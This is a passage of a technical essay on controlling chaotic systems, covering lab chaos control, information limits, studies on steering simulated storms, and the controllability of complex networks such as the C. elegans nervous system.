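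They held the ribbon in a regular motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with corrections of at most 9%. Like the imagined pinball player who nudges the ball after every bounce, the controller had to predict only one cycle ahead, a little over a second. The ribbon was an easy case, though, because its motion involved few variables and the computer could calculate each correction about a thousand times faster than the ribbon moved.

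Lasers change much faster. Rajarshi Roy's group worked with one whose brightness fluctuated chaotically because it used a crystal to turn infrared light into green light. They had too little time to calculate full corrections, so they used a cruder method, briefly adjusting the laser's power supply in proportion to the gap between its brightness and a reference value. When the chaos was weak, adjustments of a few percent produced regular patterns. They also steadied the laser at strong green output, but lost control whenever they changed its power. Later experimenters followed the orbit as the power changed, and kept the laser's infrared output stable at up to three times the power at which it starts to produce a beam.

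In *Controlling Cardiac Chaos*, Garfinkel (1992) tested chaos control on pieces of rabbit heart that were kept beating outside the body and given the drug ouabain to make their rhythm irregular. No setting could change the whole tissue quickly enough for the original method, so the computer changed the system's state instead, triggering individual beats early to move it onto the stable direction. This could only shorten the gap between beats, not lengthen it. After monitoring the rhythm for 5 to 60 seconds, the computer had enough data to begin, and the rhythm became periodic.

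A small piece of tissue is much simpler than a whole heart in fibrillation, the disordered and often fatal rhythm that defibrillators treat. In a fibrillating heart, the chaos varies from place to place. *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart*, from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, explains that controlling this chaos requires acting at many sites. An ordinary defibrillator avoids the problem by shocking the whole heart with about 1,000 volts. The institute's researchers found that natural irregularities in heart tissue can serve as many small control sites, so much weaker pulses can stop the fibrillation.

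Results from brain tissue were less convincing. Schiff, Jerger and colleagues, in *Controlling chaos in the brain*, used well-timed stimulation to make the bursts of activity in a network of nerve cells more regular. Reversing the strategy, which they called anticontrol, made the bursts less regular, which might help against epileptic seizures. But the baseline, simple pacing at a fixed rhythm, was already fairly good, since it also brought the bursts into step, though in a different way.

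Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, tried again to control bursting in slices of rat brain, using a program that kept updating its estimate of the orbit. The updates improved control, but the tissue still needed frequent stimulation, and tight control lasted only briefly. To find out why, they forced the tissue directly onto the supposed orbit and watched whether it stayed nearby. The results suggested that the orbit was real, but that noise and gradual changes in the tissue made it hard to keep the tissue on it. Researchers disagree about whether this bursting is chaotic.

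### What makes small corrections fail

Noise doesn't matter if every disturbance is small enough for the next correction to cancel. Ott and colleagues found that larger disturbances occasionally knock the system off its orbit, after which it wanders chaotically until it comes close enough for small corrections to work again. The method is useless if this happens often.

An opponent can cause such disturbances deliberately. In the logistic example, suppose a rival can also change r, and the controller sees each change only after it has taken effect. Even if the controller cancels every deviation perfectly, the rival can push x out of the 0.005 window by changing r by about 0.026, slightly more than half the 0.05 change available to the controller. In general, a controller must be stronger than the disturbance by at least the growth factor, which is 1.9 here. As a system becomes more unstable,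 disrupting it gets easier relative to holding it steady, and the disrupter doesn't need to know where the orbit is. This supports the view that unpredictability narrows a smarter strategist's advantage when the weaker competitor only wants to spoil the stronger one's plan. A rival who wants a particular outcome has to solve the same control problem as the controller.

Delay makes control harder because errors grow before a correction takes effect. When a metre-long stick with its weight at the top starts to lean, the lean grows by a factor of 2.7 in about a third of a second, which leaves a person time to react. With a 15 cm stick, the same growth takes about an eighth of a second, which is too fast for most people. In the logistic example, a measurement error of 0.0005 grows to 0.0065 in four steps. A controller whose corrections take effect four steps after each measurement can't keep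 x in the window, but one with equally good instruments and no extra delay easily can.

*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) handles fast systems by calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due, so prediction makes up for a lack of speed. The LessWrong commenter was right that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. In the example, halving the measurement error or doubling the largest allowed correction makes up for about one extra step of delay. Accuracy or strength must therefore grow exponentially with the delay, so a faster rival can be hard to match.

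Systems that are unstable in many directions are even harder to control. In *Viewing the Efficiency of Chaos Control*, Chanfreau and Lyyjynen (1999) controlled three linked logistic maps whose fixed point had two unstable directions. They found that for some systems the region where control works is so small or narrow that the controller has to use targeting first. The atmosphere and large networks have far more variables than these examples. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains that systems without friction also need a modified method, because errors near their orbits often rotate and so have no fixed stable and unstable directions.

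Finally, small corrections can only hold a system in behaviour it already contains. A controller who wanted to keep x at 0.5 in the logistic map would have to lower r from 3.9 to 2, a large change that removes the chaos. More complicated orbits can also require larger corrections. In an electronic circuit that Boccaletti and colleagues describe, simple orbits needed corrections of about 0.5%. Long orbits, some of which repeated only after more than 20 cycles, needed about 10% and became visibly distorted. Chaos gives little help to someone who wants an outcome the system never comes close to by itself.

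### How much information does control require?

The data-rate theorem, a result in control theory, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise a linear system. In each direction where errors grow, they multiply by some factor per step. The minimum rate, in bits per step, is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these factors. For the linearised logistic map, it is log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits per step.

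A one-dimensional example shows why. The controller knows only that the state lies in some interval, and at each step the system stretches that interval by a factor of 1.9. One bit is enough to identify which half contains the state, so each step leaves the interval 1.9/2 = 0.95 times as wide as before. The uncertainty slowly shrinks, and the controller can bring the state towards the target. With too few bits, the interval widens faster than the messages can narrow it. A correction can shift the interval but can't narrow it, so a stronger or cleverer controller faces the same limit.

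This can make a small difference in ability decisive. Suppose one controller receives an average of 0.90 bits per step and another receives 0.95. After 100 steps, the first controller's uncertainty has grown about sixfold, while the second's has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size. Only the second keeps control, although it receives just 6% more information. A third controller receiving two bits per step would correct errors much sooner than the second, but both would succeed.

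The minimum information needed for control is higher in a more unstable system. Two directions that each grow by a factor of 1.9 per step require about 1.9 bits per step, and a hundred such directions require about 93. As instability increases, a system that both sides could control becomes one that only the better-informed side can control, and eventually one that neither can. Being smarter helps with this only if the strategist gets more relevant information at each step, for example by choosing better what to measure, or wastes less of the information received.

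## Could storms be steered with small interventions?

The atmosphere is unstable in far more directions than a laser or a metal ribbon, but people hoped to control it decades before anyone controlled chaos in a laboratory. One of them was the mathematician John von Neumann, whose research group at Princeton made the first digital weather forecast in 1950, according to *Deducing Weather*. His ambition is often quoted as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk that von Neumann gave around 1950.

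In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann predicted that people would intervene in the weather within a few decades, and that hurricanes "might be corrected or at least depressed". But he described a large-scale method, spreading thin layers of coloured material over ice, or in the air above it, to change how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. He compared its cost to that of building the railways. He expected the main difficulty to be predicting the effects in detail. Control depends on prediction in his essay, unlike in Dyson's version, where control is used when prediction fails.

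The first experiments on real hurricanes didn't try to exploit chaos. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) recounts that on 16 September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide, which makes cloud water freeze, into the ring of tall clouds around the centre of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft then measured weaker winds there. The American Project Stormfury continued such experiments from 1962 to 1981, but never confirmed that seeding reliably weakens hurricanes. Hurricanes also weaken on their own, so a drop in wind after seeding is little evidence that the seeding caused it.

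In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using chaos to control the world's weather through a series of small, precisely calculated perturbations. Time reported that he had the idea in 1977, as a graduate student learning about chaos theory. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tested a small part of it in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*. Forecasters use 4D-Var to find the starting conditions that best fit recent observations, but Hoffman and his colleagues used it to find which changes to those conditions would move a simulated cyclone. Time described a simulation in which small changes to wind and temperature altered the course of Hurricane Iniki.

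### Cheap control needs long forecasts

Sawada and colleagues point out that the weather's sensitivity to small changes makes it possible to steer with small pushes, but also limits how far ahead the controller can forecast to choose them. As with targeting in simpler chaotic systems, an early push can be smaller because it has longer to grow, but errors in the controller's estimate of the weather also have longer to grow, which makes the effects of the push harder to predict.

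Most earlier simulations avoided this dilemma by assuming perfect foresight. Researchers ran a simulation without intervention, treated it as the truth, then ran it again with a push. The controller knew exactly what would have happened without the push, even beyond the point where real forecasts fail. A push chosen this way may work only in that one run.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a fairer test. One simulation serves as nature, and the controller can push it but can't see its true state. For nature they used a famous chaotic model by Edward Lorenz with only three variables. Its path traces two loops that look like a butterfly's wings, and it switches between them unpredictably. The controller's task was to keep it on one wing:

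1. Every eight time steps, take a noisy measurement of nature and use it to update three slightly different estimates of nature's state.
2. Run a forecast from each estimate.
3. If any forecast switches wings, push nature slightly at every step until the next measurement. The difference between a forecast that switches and one that doesn't gives the direction of the push.
4. Measure again and repeat.

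Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 experiments of 8,000 steps for each setting, and counted a success only if nature stayed on one wing throughout. With forecasts about 300 steps long, which is four trips round a wing, the results were:

| Size of each push | Successes when measuring all three variables | Successes when measuring only one (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
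| 0.1 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 21 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

A push of 0.05 was small compared with the uncontrolled system's movement of about 1 unit per step. For the controller that measured all three variables, the estimate of nature's state was off by about 0.32, roughly six times the size of the push. The pushes still worked because they accumulated and the controller kept checking the result. Random pushes were ineffective, so the controller needed information about which way to push.

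Control also rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered less than 2.5 trips round a wing, probably because a switch takes about 2.3 trips to develop. Beyond that minimum, better information didn't always help. The controller that measured only x had nearly three times the error in its estimates, but it did better at every push size except the smallest, possibly because its three forecasts differed more and so at least one of them predicted a switch sooner.

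Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, repeated the exercise on a larger model that imitates weather around a circle of latitude. Small pushes prevented extreme events even though the controller's observations were incomplete and imperfect. Both models are far simpler than a real storm.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues applied the method to a realistic weather model. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a grid 2,000 km across with points 5 km apart. They prepared 101 versions with slightly different humidity, picked one at random to serve as nature, and gave the other 100 to the controller as its ensemble, the set of forecasts it uses to estimate what is happening and what might happen next.

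The controller corrected the storm every hour for 72 hours, using forecasts of only the next hour. The aim was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since higher central pressure generally means weaker winds. Forecasters already have software that finds the smallest change to the estimated weather that would explain a new measurement. For each correction, the controller gave this software the desired pressure as if it were a new measurement, and the software found the smallest change that would produce that pressure.

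Sawada and colleagues restricted the controller to removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's centre. It removed the vapour about 250 km out, on the side with the most active thunderstorms. This weakened the ring of tall clouds around the centre, which then released less of the heat that drives the storm, and winds fell substantially.

The controller could weaken the cyclone by acting on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time. An earlier study of cooling the ocean surface had concluded that weakening a cyclone would require cooling about 100,000 square kilometres. To find how small the area could be, Sawada and colleagues limited the controller to points where the proposed change was largest relative to its uncertainty. The controller still succeeded when changes were limited to points at or above 92.5% of the maximum, although the storm took longer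 to weaken, but it failed at 95%, the sparsest setting.

The interventions covered a small area but still required a large effort. Each removed about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air, which amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres and the lowest 500 metres. The controller had to do something like this every hour in a new place. Sawada and colleagues equate each removal to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. The controller forecast only an hour ahead, which made its predictions reliable but gave each intervention's effect little time to grow.

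The test was also easier than reality in other ways. The same weather model produced both the controller's forecasts and the simulated atmosphere, so the forecasts had no errors from wrong physics. The controller received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. Each setting had only one simulated storm, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would work. Sawada and colleagues present the method as a way to search for interventions, and say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable.

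Control of a region would also wear off. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that steering the whole atmosphere onto a chosen path is infeasible, because it would need changes almost everywhere. A controller can at best hold one region near the desired weather for a while, until differences flow in from outside. Sawada estimates how long this lasts as

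T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E/(bF)].

Here λ is the rate at which differences grow without control, and γ is the rate at which the controller suppresses them inside the region. E is the initial difference between actual and desired weather inside the region, F is the same difference outside it, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. Like the prediction horizon, this time grows only logarithmically. A controller that suppresses differences ten times faster gains at most 2.3 Lyapunov times.

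Sawada tested small interventions on 100 pairs of paths in a simplified chaotic model. Controls that worked when spread over the whole area worked only briefly when confined to one region, and the duration varied greatly between pairs. They worked for longer when the desired state differed from the natural one mainly inside that region. A clever controller would therefore pick goals such as weakening one isolated thunderstorm, and avoid those that require the surrounding weather to change too.

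### Moving Hurricane Sandy in an AI model

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, propose pushing much earlier and relying more on the atmosphere to amplify the push. They would alter the winds that steer a hurricane rather than weaken the hurricane itself. They look upstream for places where nearby air currents separate fastest, since a push there should grow most. They tested the idea in Aurora, an AI weather model, with a single round of pushes at two or three places, several days before each event's peak.

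In a simulation of Hurricane Sandy, small pushes applied seven days before the storm reached land in 2012 shifted its track by about 322 km. In a simulation of the 2021 Texas freeze, the pushes eased the most extreme cold by about 10 °C. For a 2022 atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that can cause floods, they reduced the moisture it carried by only about 5%, even under favourable conditions.

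The pushes warmed the air locally by 6.7 to 10.4 °C and changed its humidity by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram, at least four times the change in the cyclone experiment. They are large by engineering standards, though small compared with the energy of a hurricane. Warming a block of air 25 km square and 1 km deep by 6.7 °C takes about 1.2 terawatt-hours, roughly what a large nuclear reactor generates in seven weeks. Huang and colleagues also report that control took less than 2% of the system's energy, but that figure comes from much simpler models of the atmosphere.

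They answer that nature would supply the energy. In an interview with ASU News, Upmanu Lall said that rain from cloud seeding releases terawatts of power. Each gram of water vapour that condenses does release enough heat to warm a kilogram of air by about 2.5 °C. But silver iodide acts directly by freezing water that is already liquid, and each gram frozen warms a kilogram of air by only about 0.3 °C. Warming the air by 6.7 °C through freezing alone would take about 20 grams of liquid water per kilogram of air, far more than clouds normally hold. Seeding would therefore have to set off a lot of further condensation. The Aurora experiment simply assumed the warming.

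Timing is also a problem. Qin Huang told ASU News that Aurora correctly predicted five days ahead that Sandy would hit New York and New Jersey. But the simulated push came seven days ahead, two days before the forecast Huang cites as grounds for confidence. Anyone acting that early would risk steering a harmless storm towards a city.

### Can an AI model show what a push would do?

AI weather models may be too predictable for testing this kind of control. The models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied lack Palmer's "real butterfly effect", in which errors grow faster the smaller they are. Selz and Craig checked six AI models, including Aurora, for this effect in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They started each model from five states whose differences were a thousandth of the errors in today's weather observations.

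In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of these differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Coarser versions of that model indicated that no forecast could extend beyond about 12 or 13 days, however accurate its starting point. None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. In Aurora, tiny differences grew slowly from the start, as if better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Some other models showed faster growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of them, it vanished when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor. They tested only one starting date, though their results covered the whole globe.

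Aurora would therefore be a poor guide to tiny pushes, because it would probably miss the rapid growth that makes them attractive and so underestimate their effect. It may be more reliable for pushes of 7 to 10 °C. Selz and Craig think that AI models handle the growth of large disturbances realistically, although they didn't test this. They mention possible exceptions in which small-scale disturbances matter more than usual, such as when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm, as Sandy did around the time it reached land.

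Leaving out fast-growing disturbances can also make control look more reliable than it is. In the real atmosphere, many small disturbances would have seven days to grow after the push and could alter its effect. Huang and colleagues also used Aurora both to plan the push and to evaluate the result, which is the perfect-foresight arrangement that Sawada and colleagues criticise. The 322 km result is good evidence that Aurora's forecast was sensitive to a push in those places, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have moved the real storm. A stronger test would apply the same push in a physics-based model, starting from many slightly different versions of the weather, and count how often the storm missed New York.

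A powerful search can also exploit faults in the model instead of finding real ways to change the storm. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, another AI model, to look for pushes that would reduce rain in 219 extreme events. A method designed to fool AI forecasts cut the rain by 95%, more than any other method. But in some cases the rain vanished without more falling nearby, which is physically unrealistic.

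Their own method, which keeps the altered weather closer to normal by GenCast's standards, cut rain by 31% to 85%, depending on how strongly it was applied, and moved some of it to neighbouring areas. When they tried pushes from this method in a second AI model, rainfall decreased clearly in examples from India and Brazil but only partly in one from Japan. They have not yet tested the pushes in a physics-based model. More searching power helps a weather controller only if the model is accurate enough, because otherwise the controller finds better ways to exploit the model's mistakes.

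The limit that Selz and Craig found is disputed. Vonich and Hakim extended GraphCast's forecasts to about a month by searching with hindsight, and they argue that Lorenz's early model of the two-week limit left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. If the atmosphere is that predictable, a controller could intervene earlier and more gently. But Selz and Craig traced the rapid error growth in GraphCast and other models to numerical noise, and they consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

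### What a capable actor would need

Anyone trying to steer a real storm would first need to observe it in detail. Huang and colleagues suggest combining satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and drones, but nobody has yet worked out the minimum set of measurements needed. A rival could exploit this reliance on data. Ueyama and colleagues cite research in which changes equivalent to tampering with a single weather satellite misdirected an AI forecast. A weaker side might therefore be able to spoil an attempt to steer a storm without knowing how to steer one itself.

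The actor would also need enough computing power to compare many possible pushes in time to act. Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, searched for ways to reduce rain in a physics-based model. Each option they tried required another computationally demanding simulation, so they allowed at most 300. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, reduced rain more than random search and two other methods, especially when there were many settings to choose. A better search strategy can therefore partly make up for a slower computer. AI models are much faster, and Ueyama and colleagues needed only 8.4 seconds per event, but running a model faster doesn't correct its faults.

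Carrying out the intervention is mainly an engineering problem, and intelligence helps with it less directly. A 2017 field experiment called SNOWIE tracked cloud seeding from the release of silver iodide to snow reaching the ground, showing that seeding can change precipitation locally. Thin films on water have cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reports a hypothetical suggestion from the meteorologist Eugenia Kalnay to briefly vary the drag of wind turbines. A controller following Sawada and colleagues' plan would also have to move its equipment to a new part of the storm every hour.

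Finally, the actor would need to prove that the push worked. Lall's team wants to show continuous control first, observing the result of each nudge before choosing the next, and then try cloud seeding on a storm that will stay over the ocean. Proof would also matter legally, because a storm steered away from one country may hit another. But nobody can observe what a storm would have done without the push. Huang and colleagues propose comparing large sets of simulations with and without the push, which again depends on the quality of the model.

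The alternative is to treat many real storms and leave others alone, as in a medical trial. Suppose seeding cuts a hurricane's peak wind by 10%, while forecasts of peak wind are typically wrong by 20%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 63 seeded storms and 63 unseeded ones. Project Stormfury carried out only a few experiments. Halving the forecast error to 10% would reduce the requirement to about 16 storms of each kind, so an actor could learn whether a method works from a quarter as many storms.

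## Can a whole network be controlled from a few of its nodes?

Power grids, cells and companies have a more definite structure than a storm, and people can draw them as networks of nodes joined by links. A strategist with a good map of such a network might hope to find a few nodes through which to steer the rest, rather than having to search the whole system for places where a push would matter, as with a storm.

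Liu, Slotine and Barabási offered a way to find such nodes in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They claimed that a network's wiring alone determines how many driver nodes it needs, which are the nodes that must receive outside input for someone to steer the whole network. Their definition of control is demanding. Inputs must be able to bring the network from any state to any other in finite time, so the controller must be able to set every node independently.

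### How to count driver nodes

Liu and colleagues used a linear model, in which each node changes at a rate proportional to the states of the nodes that influence it, plus any outside input. In matrix form,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of the N nodes, A lists the strength of every link, u lists the inputs, and B records which nodes receive them. The standard test of controllability, from the engineer Rudolf Kalman, builds a larger matrix:

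[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B].

B shows where the inputs push directly, AB shows where those pushes go after one link, and A²B shows where they go after two. The network is controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B] has rank N, meaning the pushes cover N independent directions.

For most real networks the test is impractical because nobody knows the strength of every link. Finding the smallest set of driver nodes in a network of N nodes could also mean testing nearly 2^N combinations, which is over a million billion for 50 nodes.

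Structural controllability avoids the first problem. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of strengths for its existing links passes Kalman's test. Almost every other choice then passes too, so the controller only needs to know which links exist.

Liu and colleagues solved the second problem with a procedure called maximum matching. Take a network of four nodes, in which A influences B and C, and B influences D:

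1. Choose as many links as possible, but never two that start at the same node or two that end at the same node. A→B and B→D are allowed. A→C can't join them, because A→B already starts at A.
2. Mark the nodes that the chosen links point to, which are B and D.
3. Give each unmarked node its own input. A and C are therefore the drivers.

Choosing A→C and B→D instead would make A and B the drivers, but the network needs two drivers either way. One input at A isn't enough because B and C both respond only to A. If the link to B is twice as strong as the link to C, B moves twice as far as C whatever the signal at A.

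A chain, in which each node influences only the next, needs one driver however long it is. A hub with 100 followers that have no other links needs 100 drivers: the hub and 99 of the followers.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. The last column below gives the result when they kept the number of links but placed them at random:

| Network | Nodes | Share that must be drivers | Share with random links |
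|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Ownership of US companies | 7,253 | 82% | 48% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | 39.6% |
| Mobile phone calls | 36,595 | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Nervous system of a worm | 297 | 16.5% | 0.3% |
| People in a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Most of the gene networks needed about 80% or more of their nodes as drivers, while two people would be enough to control the consulting firm's network. The researchers had thought that gene networks might need few drivers, because they control the cell, and that social networks might need many. Two online social networks, based on votes and trust, did need more than half of their members as drivers.

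Sparse networks with a few large hubs need the most drivers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the links but kept the number entering and leaving each node the same, the share of drivers hardly changed. In a large random network with an average of k links per node, the share falls roughly as e^(−k/2), so raising the average from 10 links to 20 cuts it about 150-fold.

Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs. A hub sends the same signal to every node it links to, so most of those nodes need another source of control.

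### Could one input be enough?

The number of nodes needed to control a network depends on what a node is assumed to do when nothing influences it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the node's state then never changes unless the map includes a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected that real nodes rarely behave like this. Proteins break down, and a nerve cell that receives no signals returns to its normal activity.

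A node that decays at its own rate in effect influences itself. When every node does this, the matching procedure includes a link from each node back to itself. It can choose all of these links together, since no two share a start or an end, and they mark every node. One input is then enough for almost any network, however it is wired.

A single input may have to enter at several nodes, because the nodes that receive it must together have paths to all the others. Cowan and colleagues called their single-input conclusion neither reasonable nor practical, and used it to argue that structural controllability is the wrong tool.

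Liu and Barabási replied in their later review that the result depends on the decay rates being independent. If every node decays at exactly the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no decay. Cowan and colleagues had also conceded that ignoring decay may be reasonable when control happens much faster than the nodes decay. The yeast network may therefore need thousands of inputs or just one, depending on its decay rates and the speed of control, which the network map doesn't show.

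### Controllable on paper

Two nodes are enough to show how little a yes-or-no answer can tell a controller. Imagine two leaky tanks sharing one pump, which always adds the same amount of water to both or removes the same amount from both. Let x₁ and x₂ be their water levels relative to normal, p₁ and p₂ the rates at which these differences decay, and u the action of the pump:

x₁′ = −p₁x₁ + u

x₂′ = −p₂x₂ + u.

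Kalman's matrix has the columns (1, 1) and (−p₁, −p₂). Its determinant is p₁ − p₂, so the tanks are controllable whenever their rates differ, however slightly.

To raise only the first tank when it leaks slightly more slowly, the controller has to add a lot of water to both, wait for the second to lose a little more, and then pump both down until the second is back to normal. The closer the two rates are, the more water this takes. Control energy measures the effort as the total of u² over time. With unlimited time, the least energy that raises tank 1 by one unit and leaves tank 2 at normal is

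2p₁(p₁ + p₂)²/(p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 1, this gives:

| Decay rate p₂ | Energy to raise both tanks by 1 | Energy to raise only tank 1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 | 882 |
| 1.01 | 4.02 | 80,802 |
| 1.001 | 4.002 | about 8 million |

Changing both tanks' levels together still takes little energy, but the energy needed to make them differ becomes impossibly large. If a second pump were connected to tank 1 alone, raising that tank's level would take an energy of 2, whatever the other tank's rate.

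### How energy grows with the size of the network

Long chains have a similar problem. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain in which each node passes on half its value at every step. By the matching count, it is as easy to control as any network can be, since it needs only one driver. But raising the last of 20 nodes by one unit requires a push of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, at the first. The energy required is the square of the push, about 275 billion. Adding a second driver at the eleventh node reduces the worst-case energy to about 262,000, roughly a million times less.

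Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, found the same pattern in more general networks that come to rest on their own. The energy needed for the hardest change grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of nodes and D the number of drivers. Ignoring constant factors, that change in a 100-node network would need about 10⁴³ units of energy with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. The formula matched their calculations for several real networks. Some changes take little energy even with few drivers, so a strategist who happens to want one of those may do well.

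The smallest possible set of drivers can therefore be a bad choice. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015), Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated control of random networks of 100 nodes, using the drivers that matching selected. Among the networks that needed the fewest drivers, only about 10% of those with an average of four links per node could be controlled in practice, and almost none of those with six or eight. In the networks that couldn't be controlled, small calculation errors grew so much that the network ended far from its target.

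Chen and colleagues explain that with fewer drivers, each one has to act through a longer chain of nodes. More precise arithmetic made only a few of the networks controllable in practice, but adding a few well-placed inputs greatly reduced the energy needed for control.

The energy needed to control a network also depends on how fast the network moves by itself. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (Lindmark and Altafini, 2018) reports that a controller needs less energy when a network's natural motions grow or fade slowly, because the inputs have less to overcome. An unstable network amplifies a small push away from rest, but bringing it back takes a lot of energy.

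Lindmark and Altafini also found that control takes less energy when the drivers are nodes whose outgoing links are strong relative to their incoming ones. In sparse random networks, choosing drivers this way more than halved the worst-case energy compared with choosing at random. In some networks with very uneven links, it cut the energy by orders of magnitude. A strategist who knows which nodes to drive can gain a lot from uneven links, even though such networks need more drivers for full control.

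Few strategists need to control a whole network. A general, for example, may need to influence three ministries rather than every official in the government. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) showed that steering a chosen subset of nodes can require directly controlling fewer nodes than steering the whole network would. In a branching network without loops, one node can control a whole set of targets if each lies a different number of links from it.

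### When the linear model misleads

All these energy results come from linear models, in which doubling a push doubles its effect. Real networks usually behave this way only for small changes around a resting state. Yan and colleagues accept that their results apply to non-linear systems only locally, so we can infer little from them about a change as large as turning a diseased cell into a healthy one.

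In *Is Control controlled by its need to control?* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that even the driver count can be badly wrong for this reason. He cited an analysis of networks with non-linear behaviour by Wen-Xu Wang and colleagues, which found that a single driver is enough, whatever the wiring, if all links run both ways and one number describes each node. Shalizi concluded that ignoring the network leads to mistakes, but that knowing only the network isn't enough to be useful to a controller.

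The map may also leave out influences that matter. Cowan and colleagues point out that the food webs in the 2011 study recorded each feeding relationship as a one-way link, although predators and prey affect each other's numbers. If the links ran in both directions, each species in a pair could mark the other in the matching procedure, so neither would need its own input.

Non-linearity can also make control easier. Many non-linear systems have several resting states, each surrounded by a region from which the system settles into that state by itself. Liu and Barabási describe methods that push a system just far enough to enter the right region and then let it settle. Like the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method, these work only for behaviour that the system already contains.

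### Predicting which neurons move a worm

The best experimental support for the wiring approach comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections between them from electron microscope images. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) used that map to predict which neurons the worm needs for movement.

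*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, a follow-up that applied the theory to pairs and triplets of neurons, describes the calculation. The inputs are the neurons that sense gentle touch, and the targets are the 95 muscle cells of the body wall. The calculation removes neurons from the map and counts how many muscles the inputs can still control independently. If the number falls, the theory predicts that losing those neurons will affect movement.

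The sharpest test involved four neurons of the same type, called DD, which relax muscles along the worm's back. The theory predicted that losing DD4 or DD5 would matter but losing DD2 or DD3 would not. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* (Chew, Walker and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. The team killed one neuron in each young worm with a laser, and prepared control worms in the same way but without the laser. Once the worms were adults, the team filmed each for 15 minutes as it moved freely on food, and used software to measure 702 features of its movement.

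As predicted, killing DD4 or DD5 changed how the back part of the body moved, while killing DD2 or DD3 did not. The groups had 18 to 31 worms each. Yan and colleagues ran the DD2 and DD5 experiment twice but the DD3 and DD4 experiment only once, so the evidence for DD3 and DD4 is weaker. The predictions also held up when they deleted weak connections from the map, added missing ones or rewired some, which suggests that a slightly wrong map can still be useful.

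This success is some evidence against dismissing the wiring count altogether. If each cell had its own independent decay rate, as in Cowan and colleagues' version, one input could control everything downstream of it. Removing a neuron would then matter only if it cut some muscles off completely, so the theory would probably have failed to tell the four DD neurons apart. But the experiment tested which parts the worm needs for movement. Nobody used the theory to steer a worm, which would have required the right signals as well as the right neurons.

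### What a strategist gains from a map

Liu and Barabási write that a controller needs an accurate map of the network, the laws by which the nodes affect one another, and precise values for the quantities in those laws. Controllers rarely have all three for a real network. As of 2016, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible interactions. Engineers may have a good map of a communication network but no equations for its traffic, while biochemists may know the equations for a set of reactions but not their rates.

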